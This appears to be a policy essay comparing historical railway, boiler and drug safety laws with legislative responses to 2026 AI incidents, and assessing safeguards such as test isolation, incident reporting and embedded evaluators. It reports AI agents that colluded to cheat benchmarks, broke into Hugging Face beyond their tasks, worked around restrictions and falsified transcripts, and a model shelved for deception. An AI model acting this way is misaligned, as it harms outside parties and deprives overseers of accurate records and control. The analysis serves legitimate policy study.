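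Regular inspection became a practical remedy for boiler explosions in 1855, when the engineer William Fairbairn and a group of Manchester steam users founded an association to provide it. Members paid £2 to join and 30 shillings (£1.50) a year for each boiler. Insurance companies soon offered inspections too. Inspected boilers had a good safety record, but the firms that volunteered may have been more careful to begin with. In 1870 inspectors covered fewer than 20,000 of the country's 100,000 to 200,000 boilers, and they could not stop an owner from using a boiler they thought dangerous.

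Fairbairn had founded the association partly to remove "any pretence for Government inspection", and the private inspectors opposed such inspection for decades. MPs introduced Bills for compulsory inspection in 1869 and 1870 but withdrew both. A select committee then rejected the idea, partly because it feared that owners would feel less responsible for safety. Its chairman was also on the committee of Fairbairn's association.

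After a boiler explosion at Batley, Yorkshire, killed 16 people, an MP asked the Home Secretary on 31 January 1881 to consider legislation. The Boiler Explosions Act became law on 12 July 1882, at least 75 weeks after the accident. It let the Board of Trade investigate explosions, but it did not require boiler inspections or qualifications for boiler operators.

Bartrip concludes that no important group had consistently pressed for more. The trade unions took up the question only in the mid-1870s, and they cared more about the competence of boiler attendants than about inspection. In the 1860s the Home Office and the Board of Trade had each tried to leave the problem to the other.

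Deaths were also falling by the time Parliament acted, from an average of 71 a year in the 1860s to 40 in 1881. Stronger steel, better construction and private inspection probably helped. The association had shown that inspection worked, but its existence also gave opponents an argument that no law was needed.

### The sulfanilamide deaths

The American drug law of 1938 did not require any particular device. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections, as a liquid, so its chief chemist dissolved it in diethylene glycol, a deadly poison. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell but not its safety, and the law at the time did not require it to. The mixture killed 105 people, many of them children, according to Global Health NOW's *Elixir Sulfanilamide*.

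*Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) explains that a few simple tests on animals would have revealed the danger, and that medical journals had already reported that the solvent could damage the kidneys. The Food and Drug Administration, the federal drug regulator, could seize the medicine only because the name "elixir" falsely implied that it contained alcohol. If the company had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no legal power to recover it.

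A Bill to replace the drug law of 1906 had been stuck in Congress for years, although by 1937 its supporters and opponents had settled most of their disagreements. The new Act became law on 25 June 1938, about 37 weeks after doctors in Oklahoma reported the deaths to the American Medical Association. Because of the poisonings, Congress added a section that required companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. Armagh had much less influence on the content of the 1889 Act.

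Nobody in 1938 could know what dangers the drugs of the 1950s would pose, but scientists did know how to test a substance for toxicity. The remedy available was therefore a way of finding hazards, unlike a brake or a signal, which guards against a known one. Compliance was also simpler because the new section applied to drugs not yet on sale, so companies had no old equipment to replace.

Ballentine credits the section with protecting the United States 25 years later from thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. She worked for the agency and was writing in its magazine, so she was not neutral. But Britain and Germany did suffer a thalidomide disaster, and the United States avoided one on that scale.

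Other dangerous medicines had not led to a new law. Dinitrophenol had caused deaths and blindness, and cinchophen had caused fatal liver damage. Doctors were still seeing new victims of dinitrophenol in 1937, years after it went on sale, whereas the sulfanilamide deaths all came within about two months.

### The cases compared

The last column counts from the date of the law or order. The judgements about maturity are rough.

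| Event | Weeks to law | Maturity of remedy | Type of rule | Years to compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armagh, 1889 | 11 | Mature, and already common | Power to order companies to fit equipment | About 4 for most brakes, under 10 for block working on double track |
| Chatsworth, 2008 | 5 | Immature, with many untested components | Duty to install by a fixed date, with a choice of system | 12 |
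| Terra Cotta, 1906 | About 2,100 (40 years) | Mature, and common on major railroads | Regulator's order for faster lines | Unclear |
| Batley boiler explosion, 1881 | At least 75 | Mature, but fewer than a fifth of boilers inspected | Official inquiry after an explosion | No safety measure to install |
| Sulfanilamide, 1937 | 37 | Mature testing methods | Proof of safety before sale | Applied to each new drug |

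The maturity of a remedy is a poor guide to how quickly it became law. The least mature remedy became law fastest, and one of the most mature took 40 years. Having a proposal ready doesn't explain the difference either, because every case had one. Congress already had a train control Bill before Chatsworth and a drug Bill before the sulfanilamide deaths. But Parliament was also already considering a boiler Bill when Batley came up, and the Interstate Commerce Commission had drafted a Bill on block signals in 1903.

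A remedy's maturity seems to matter more for compliance, although only Armagh and Chatsworth allow a real comparison. Most large British companies had much of the equipment before the Act, while in 2008 almost no American railroad had a system that met the new definition. Widespread use is good evidence that a remedy works, but it also leaves less work to do once a law passes. Two cases cannot show whether the British Act was easier to carry out because the equipment was proven or because companies had less left to install.

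### The bias in studying accidents that led to laws

Five hand-picked cases can disprove a universal claim. Chatsworth shows that a law can come quickly without a mature remedy, and American block signals show that a mature remedy can exist for a very long time without a law requiring it. But the cases cannot show how often either happens, and four of the five were included partly because historians or officials had already written about the laws that followed.

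*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) calls the claim that safety laws follow disasters "a commonplace assertion" in the study of regulation. The evidence for it usually comes from working backwards from laws to the disasters that preceded them, which can be very misleading.

Suppose there were 120 serious accidents, 100 of which had a mature remedy, and one accident in ten led to a law whether or not its remedy was mature. Of the 12 resulting laws, 10 (83 per cent) would have a mature remedy behind them. Someone who studied only those laws might conclude that a mature remedy made a law more likely, although it made no difference. They could see the mistake only by including the 108 accidents that led to no law, because 90 of those (also 83 per cent) had a mature remedy too.

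Accidents that brought no safety law are harder to find. Bartrip cites a complaint that historians have concentrated on successful reforms and neglected the failures. Several British railway accidents before 1889 brought no comparable law, but they are well known partly because people later looked for the origins of the 1889 Act.

The Option Space, a newsletter on AI policy, took a better approach to a related question by comparing disasters that did and did not lead to international agreements. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986, governments agreed on two binding conventions within five months. The Fukushima accident of 2011 had the same severity rating but led only to a non-binding plan, and Three Mile Island in 1979 led to no new treaty. The newsletter lists available solutions as one of five conditions that seem to help, along with existing institutions, a clear cause, harm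 across borders and favourable politics. But it chose well-documented cases and judged the conditions in each case after the outcome was known. The judgements about maturity in the table above have the same weakness.

How quickly a law followed an accident also depends on which accident one counts from. Congress passed the law on positive train control five weeks after the Chatsworth accident, but 39 years after the one at Darien in 1969. Parliament passed the 1889 Act eleven weeks after Armagh, but eleven years after a similar collision on the same company's line in 1878. People usually count from the last big accident before a law, which makes Parliament and Congress look much quicker than they were.

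## AI incidents up to December 2026 and the laws around them

The best candidate for an AI counterpart to Armagh is a July 2026 break-in, in which about 700 AI agents run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, attacked another company's computer systems. An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a many-step task with little human direction. Nobody died, and the known damage was small, but members of Congress introduced a Bill within two weeks, and California sued OpenAI in November. By early December, 21 weeks after the break-in, neither Congress nor California seems to have passed a law requiring AI developers to adopt any safety measure in response.

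### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 8 July OpenAI started running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether an agent can use a particular weakness in a piece of software to break into it. Each agent was supposed to work without contact with the others or access to the internet. OpenAI had not set out to test the defences of Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

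The most detailed independent account of what happened is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August 2026. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and one person from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and on the evening of 8 July one of them set up a message board that the others could find. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files. They formed teams and divided the work, and one agent sent hundreds of assignments. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of one of their projects on 11 July, and about 700 agents took part. Their written reasoning showed they recognised that the attack was outside their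 assigned tasks.

METR concluded that the agents' main aim seemed to be learning how the scoring program worked, not stealing the answers. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but they expected the program to reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents could apparently have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

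Hugging Face gave a simpler explanation, saying the intruders seemed to be after the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). METR's explanation is better supported because METR had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. But the transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they said were often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also falsified small parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated.

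The intruders reached five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on its other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. One of the investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and feared it might be the last. A warning shot here means an AI incident serious enough to raise concern about worse ones but small enough to recover from.

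### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, then searched its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), dated 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic added a fourth case on 9 September. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Anthropic's first search, of 141,000 transcripts, had missed that case, and that a wider search of 481 million found no others.

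In all four cases, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but someone had set up the test wrongly and the model was online. Anthropic put the incidents down only partly to that mistake. It also judged the models' behaviour misaligned, meaning contrary to what their developer intended, because they discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but it also signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently for eight weeks.

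The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a fifth case on 4 August, in which the model Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had given the model internet access deliberately, so a mistaken connection cannot explain this case.

On 9 October, Anthropic reported further incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

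Meta and Google also confirmed cases. CNN reported Meta's in August (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*), and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's model had entered three companies' systems (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*). Four developers were affected in one summer, so the problem went beyond one badly run test.

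### Deaths, visibility and investigation

About 80 people died at Armagh and none in the AI incidents, which were also much harder for outsiders to see. Hundreds of people survived the Armagh collision and could describe it the same day. The public learned of the breakout at OpenAI from the company, ten days after the attack began. According to Xinhua, California alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

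Late disclosure also matters politically, because it means these incidents were not focusing events in Birkland's full sense. OpenAI, Anthropic and the others knew about them first and wrote the first descriptions.

The two main investigations were also set up very differently. Hutchinson was a government inspector who reported 26 days after the collision, while METR worked at OpenAI's invitation. OpenAI set the dates that the investigators could examine and could remove any non-public information from their report. METR stated that, apart from cuts noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted computing credits worth about $400,000. It also admitted that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected its decisions on drafting and redaction, but it stood by its findings. OpenAI twice invited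 the team back and supplied more data when they pointed out gaps.

The investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned remedies, which was its most important limit for lawmakers. METR's report therefore contained no finding comparable to Hutchinson's on the automatic brake that legislators could quote. METR later argued for independent investigations of root causes, including whether a developer's planned countermeasures would work. The Decoder reported METR's view that such a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

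### The laws already made

Three laws on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, had been enacted before the break-in. Their main terms follow.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | European Union, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Signed September 2025 | Signed December 2025, then amended | Adopted June 2024 |
| Who is bound | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | Much the same companies | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
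| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it, and publish a report on each new model | Publish a safety framework and follow it | For systemic-risk models: test them, assess and reduce the risks, and keep them secure |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
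| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |

SB 53 was therefore in force when the agents attacked Hugging Face, but it may not have required OpenAI to report the attack. Most of its definition of a "critical safety incident" depends on physical harm. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law limits that term to dangers of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if it does so outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The falsified transcripts might qualify, but a company could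 reasonably dispute that.

The European definition has a similar gap. A "serious incident" means death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A voluntary code of practice under the EU AI Act fits these events better, because it gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. The EU AI Act also exempts research and testing of models not yet on the market, and at least one model in the July attack was an internal OpenAI model.

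Legislators had prepared for a disaster, but the first big incident was a near miss. The Board of Trade had done better here, because its inspectors also reported on accidents much smaller than Armagh.

None of these three laws followed an AI disaster. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a tougher Bill in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. The Bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, rebuilt SB 53 around their recommendations in July 2025 (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). The resulting law was weaker, and Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributed the loss of safety and liability provisions to lobbying by the technology industry.

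AI legislation can clearly pass without a disaster. Stronger legislation might still need one, because the two American laws mainly require companies to publish and report information, as the British Acts on railway returns did in the 1870s. The European Act is better evidence against the need for a disaster, since it requires companies to reduce serious risks and sets fines that would hurt a very large company, though it leaves companies considerable freedom over how to reduce those risks.

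### Congress

Politicians in Washington were already becoming interested in frontier AI before the break-in. In early June, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most capable models before release. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) described this as a sharp change of policy. On 25 June, a House member introduced a Bill that would make frontier developers report dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026).

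The first Bill after the attack came on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It would require companies to be able to shut down their models and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in some emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). On 3 September a Democrat and a Republican in the House proposed security standards for AI agents, in a Bill that Sabin linked to the breach (*Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*, 2026). On 1 October Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy proposed criminal and civil liability for companies whose agents hack others (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026).

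The most promising attempt was a set of talks between senior senators from both parties. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). On 10 September people close to the talks expected a Bill within days. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) said it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce one before the November elections.

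The break-in may not have been the main reason for these talks. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that, according to anonymous sources who knew of the negotiations, the resignation of an Anthropic researcher largely motivated the Bill. These sources could be wrong about senators' motives, but it would be a mistake to count every AI Bill of that autumn as a response to the Hugging Face break-in.

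On 19 November, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, formed a caucus on AI safety. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a press release that cited the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents as reasons for Congress to develop policy. A caucus can draft and promote Bills but cannot pass them.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three detailed proposals made by 4 December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

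- The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and set safety standards that models must meet.

The SAFE AI Act was the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. Its emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues considered far too slow for the pace of AI. The Board of Trade gave the Great Northern of Ireland the same 18 months to fit its brakes and signals.

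In early December the AI bills were still in committee, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Any that had not passed when the new Congress convened in January would lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### The White House accord

The Trump administration preferred an agreement with the companies. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. Its four points centre on independent audits and internal controls over the companies' own models. The vice president, JD Vance, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). An executive order issued the same day was meant to replace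 the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026).

The safety accord between the White House and major AI developers has no legal force, though a headline called it "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In October, Trump put a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of AI policy. Its members include Vance and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

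On 3 December the task force and the companies set deadlines for the four goals. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) still called the goals parts of a "nonbinding accord". The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gave January dates for control standards and for reviews by company boards. Deadlines make the accord easier to check, because anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired its auditor. A company that has not will have broken a promise to the president, which may worry it more than a small fine would, but no court could enforce the promise as if it were a safety law.

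### California's orders, laws and lawsuit

California went further than Washington, but by early December it too had imposed no new safety duty on developers. On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) linked the order to alarm over the rogue AI incidents and noted that it revived parts of the Bill he had vetoed in 2024. The order binds the agencies and would bind companies only through later regulations or laws.

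Newsom had also signed two relevant Bills by then or soon after. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Both had been before the legislature since 2025, so their sponsors cannot have proposed them in response to the incidents, but the incidents might have made Newsom more willing to sign.

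Neither SB 53 nor SB 813 seems to force a developer to submit to an assessment. The best evidence is the state's follow-up, published on 18 November and summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), which recommended mandatory safety standards, mandatory independent testing, wider incident reporting and a power to order an emergency shutdown. The state would hardly have recommended mandatory independent testing if SB 813 already required it. The recommendation on reporting also suggests that officials saw the gap in SB 53's incident reporting rules.

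Two days earlier, on 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had sued OpenAI. The complaint relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, both much older than any AI law. It accuses OpenAI of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public about its safety practices. Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). It also accused OpenAI of obstructing its inquiry by answering subpoenas with little more than public information and blog posts (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

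OpenAI replied that it was already working on the problem and that the suit targeted something "every major AI lab" faced, in the words of The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google support the second point. They weaken the charge that OpenAI was unusually careless, but also strengthen the case for a rule that applies to all major labs.

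The suit could still produce something binding, because California is asking for court orders that would make OpenAI stop the alleged practices. Those orders would apply only to OpenAI, and only if California wins. The size of any fines would depend on how the court counted violations. The law allows $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, so if the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be only 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000. Other ways of counting could produce a much higher figure. The state is also asking for any profits from the alleged violations.

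### China and Britain

In September, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Such a channel lets one government warn or question the other after an incident, but it sets no rules for how companies build or test models.

Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. It won the election but had introduced no such Bill by early 2026. The AI Security Institute works mainly by agreement with developers and cannot order a company to do anything, much like the railway inspectors on existing lines before 1889. Its August report on Claude Mythos 5 was nevertheless the only major disclosure that summer from a government body rather than a developer.

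### Twenty-one weeks

The dates can be counted as they were for 1889, from the day the attack on Hugging Face began.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Days since 11 July | Does it bind developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Kill switch Bill in the House | 12 | No, still pending |
| 3 September | House Bill on the security of agents | 54 | No, only a proposal |
| 18 September | Newsom's order to state agencies | 69 | No, it binds the agencies |
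| 29 September | White House accord | 80 | Not in law |
| 1 October | Senate Bill on liability for hacking | 82 | No, only a proposal |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | 128 | Only OpenAI, and only if a court orders it |
| 18 November | California's recommendations | 130 | No |
| 3 December | Deadlines under the accord | 145 | Not in law |

The 1889 Act became law 79 days after the Armagh disaster. The 79th day after the Hugging Face attack was 28 September, when the Senate talks were failing and the White House was a day away from announcing a voluntary accord. By 5 December, 147 days (21 weeks) had passed since the attack. About 19 and a half weeks had passed since OpenAI's disclosure, which is a fairer starting point because legislators could not have known earlier.

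Too little time has passed to conclude that no law will follow, since the American drug law of 1938 and the British Boiler Explosions Act both took longer. But those laws followed deaths, while sponsors of the AI Bills must argue from an attack that reached five datasets.

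## Which AI safeguards are ready to be required by law

Legislators can choose from at least five safeguards to require after an AI incident. None was as ready in December 2026 as the automatic brake was in 1889. Isolating models under test and reporting incidents come closest, because companies already do both to some extent and neither requires a new invention. Training models to behave well is the furthest from ready, although it would be the most useful if it worked reliably.

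The table scores each safeguard on the four conditions used for the railway devices. The entries are judgements, and some rest on evidence that is only a few months old.

| Safeguard | Hazard understood | Works in daily use | Easy to inspect | Cost bearable | Resembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating tests from the internet | Yes | Usually, with serious failures | Mostly | Yes, with exceptions | The brake of 1889 |
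| Reporting incidents | Yes | Yes, in other industries | Partly | Yes | The brake of 1889 |
| Access for outside evaluators | Yes | Only in early pilots | Access yes, its adequacy no | Yes, but evaluators are scarce | Something in between |
| Alignment tests before release | Partly | Better at finding faults than ruling them out | Partly | Yes | Something in between |
| Training models to behave well | Partly | Not reliably | No | Yes | A remedy still being invented |

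### Isolating models under test

Isolation means running a model on computers that cannot reach anything outside the test. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, puts these "sandboxed" environments first among the company's protections during research. The danger had become clear that summer, when models that could break into computer systems did so outside their tests.

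The incidents suggest that isolation can fail in two ways. Trying to open an outside web page from the test machine before the run began would have caught the set-up error in Anthropic's four cases. An inspector could do the same check about as easily as the Board of Trade's inspectors could disconnect a brake pipe and watch the brake blocks.

OpenAI's case is harder because its agents broke out of an environment that was supposed to be closed. An inspector who found no open connection one day could not rule out that hundreds of agents skilled at finding weaknesses would find one the next. Cutting the physical connection would remove most of that doubt but is awkward for models that run in large shared data centres.

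In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which showed that a large developer can manage without it for a while. A permanent ban would be more of a burden, mainly because evaluators would learn less. Some tests are meant to find out what a model does on the real internet, which is presumably why the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 a connection.

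A performance condition would suit this safeguard well. The law could require that a model being tested for hacking ability be unable to reach any computer outside the test. The company would choose the method, and a regulator could grant exceptions. But the rule would cover only tests, and some of the incidents Anthropic reported in October happened during ordinary internal use, where a model often needs access to real systems to be useful.

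### Reporting incidents

Incident reporting is cheap, and California and the European Union already require it. The main defect is in how they define an incident, since neither definition clearly covers the attack on Hugging Face.

A legislature could fix much of this by defining an incident by what the model did. If developers had to report every case in which their model entered someone else's computer system without permission, the rule would have covered the Hugging Face incident and Anthropic's four cases, whether or not anyone came to harm. The rule would need some lower limit, because agents that attempt millions of tasks will do many small things nobody authorised, and officials who received a report on each could easily overlook the serious ones.

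Checking that a company has reported everything is harder. Only the Hexthorpe accident revealed that one railway's returns on block working were wrong. AI developers at least keep transcripts of what their models do, and Anthropic found its cases by searching old transcripts. But its first search missed a case, and some of OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of their transcripts. A duty to report would therefore be much stronger if companies also had to keep records and search them regularly.

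Reporting can show a government which companies lack safeguards, although it does not itself prevent accidents. The railway returns of the 1870s showed the Board of Trade which companies lacked good brakes, and by 1889 the minister could give Parliament the figures. No government has comparable figures on how AI developers isolate and test their models.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testing of AI models began on a small scale. OpenAI has let independent groups test early versions of its models before release since GPT-4, released in 2023, according to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*. Early in 2026 several companies went further and gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Each company approved what non-public information METR could disclose, according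 to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. The six evaluators got company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

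The terms differ a good deal. The table sets out three of the arrangements. The information on METR's right to publish comes from Boero (2026), *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, and the rest comes from the evaluators' own accounts.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
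| Can the company veto a report? | No | It can request redactions | It can request redactions |
| What it may redact | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publishing | – | Nothing learned from talking to staff, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Nothing about models that only OpenAI uses |
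| What evaluators may say about the limits | Whether findings depended on redacted material | How redactions affect the conclusions | Whether restrictions affected the conclusions |

Even without a veto over a report, a company can limit what readers can check by redacting evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR had found most informative because Anthropic redacted it, saying the information could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can see how much is missing, but they have to take a large part of the argument on trust.

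Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that gave Anthropic a stronger legal power, a veto over the whole review, but Anthropic neither vetoed nor redacted anything. However, the reviewers had seen only the company's internal report. Evaluators with deeper access see more that a company has legitimate reasons to hide, so a law would need to be more specific about who decides which reasons are legitimate.

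Access has already led to some public disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The disagreement is mild, but a company might not volunteer this sort of information.

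OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. Its principles for outside assessors, set out in September, included time to fix a problem before anyone publishes it, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A delay makes sense because a report on an unfixed security weakness could help attackers. The Board of Trade also held back its report on Armagh for months, but the minister had a copy and quoted it to Parliament in August 1889. The full version of Transluce's findings will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, but the published terms don't provide for a copy to any public authority. A law could set a maximum delay and require the unredacted report to go to a regulator at once.

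Critics say that OpenAI has not kept its promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Transluce agrees that its own access is not "employee-like". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that the narrowed pilot might leave Apollo unable to reach a finding.

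Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to do it, but thought it fell well short of what OpenAI's chief executive had pledged on 12 September. He also thought Goodfire's part in it looked much like contract work. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and its main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers.

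*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful estimate of how far auditing has come. It describes four levels of assurance. The first is the best current practice, and the paper recommends the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, and only at the fourth could auditors rule out serious deception by the company. It was written in January, and the autumn agreements have probably moved practice towards the second level.

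A law could require AI companies to give auditors access now, but it could not yet require auditors to guarantee that a company is honest. Requiring access would still change a lot, because OpenAI now chooses its evaluators, approves the individual staff Transluce sends, and decides whether they may see more than was first agreed. The Board of Trade's inspectors did not need the railways' permission to investigate an accident.

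### Tests before release and GPT-6.1 Astra

An alignment test checks whether a model does what its developer and users intend. For example, testers might give the model a task that it can finish faster by exceeding its authority, then see whether it does so and whether it admits doing so.

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what it had done (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026). Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations of these behaviours. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports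 that OpenAI saw what it considered high levels of deception.

This is the best evidence that alignment tests are already useful. Before the public had access to the model, the tests found faults much like those behind the summer's incidents, and OpenAI then gave up a planned release despite fierce competition. But OpenAI wrote the tests, set the passing standard and made the decision itself, while its safety record was under heavy scrutiny. When it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, outsiders had no agreed standard for judging whether that model should have passed.

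A law could require a developer to run such tests and publish the results without defining a pass. It could also forbid the release of a model that does worse than its predecessor, a rule that would have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. Compliance with that rule is easy to check, but the rule is weak because a company with a poor first model would only have to avoid getting worse.

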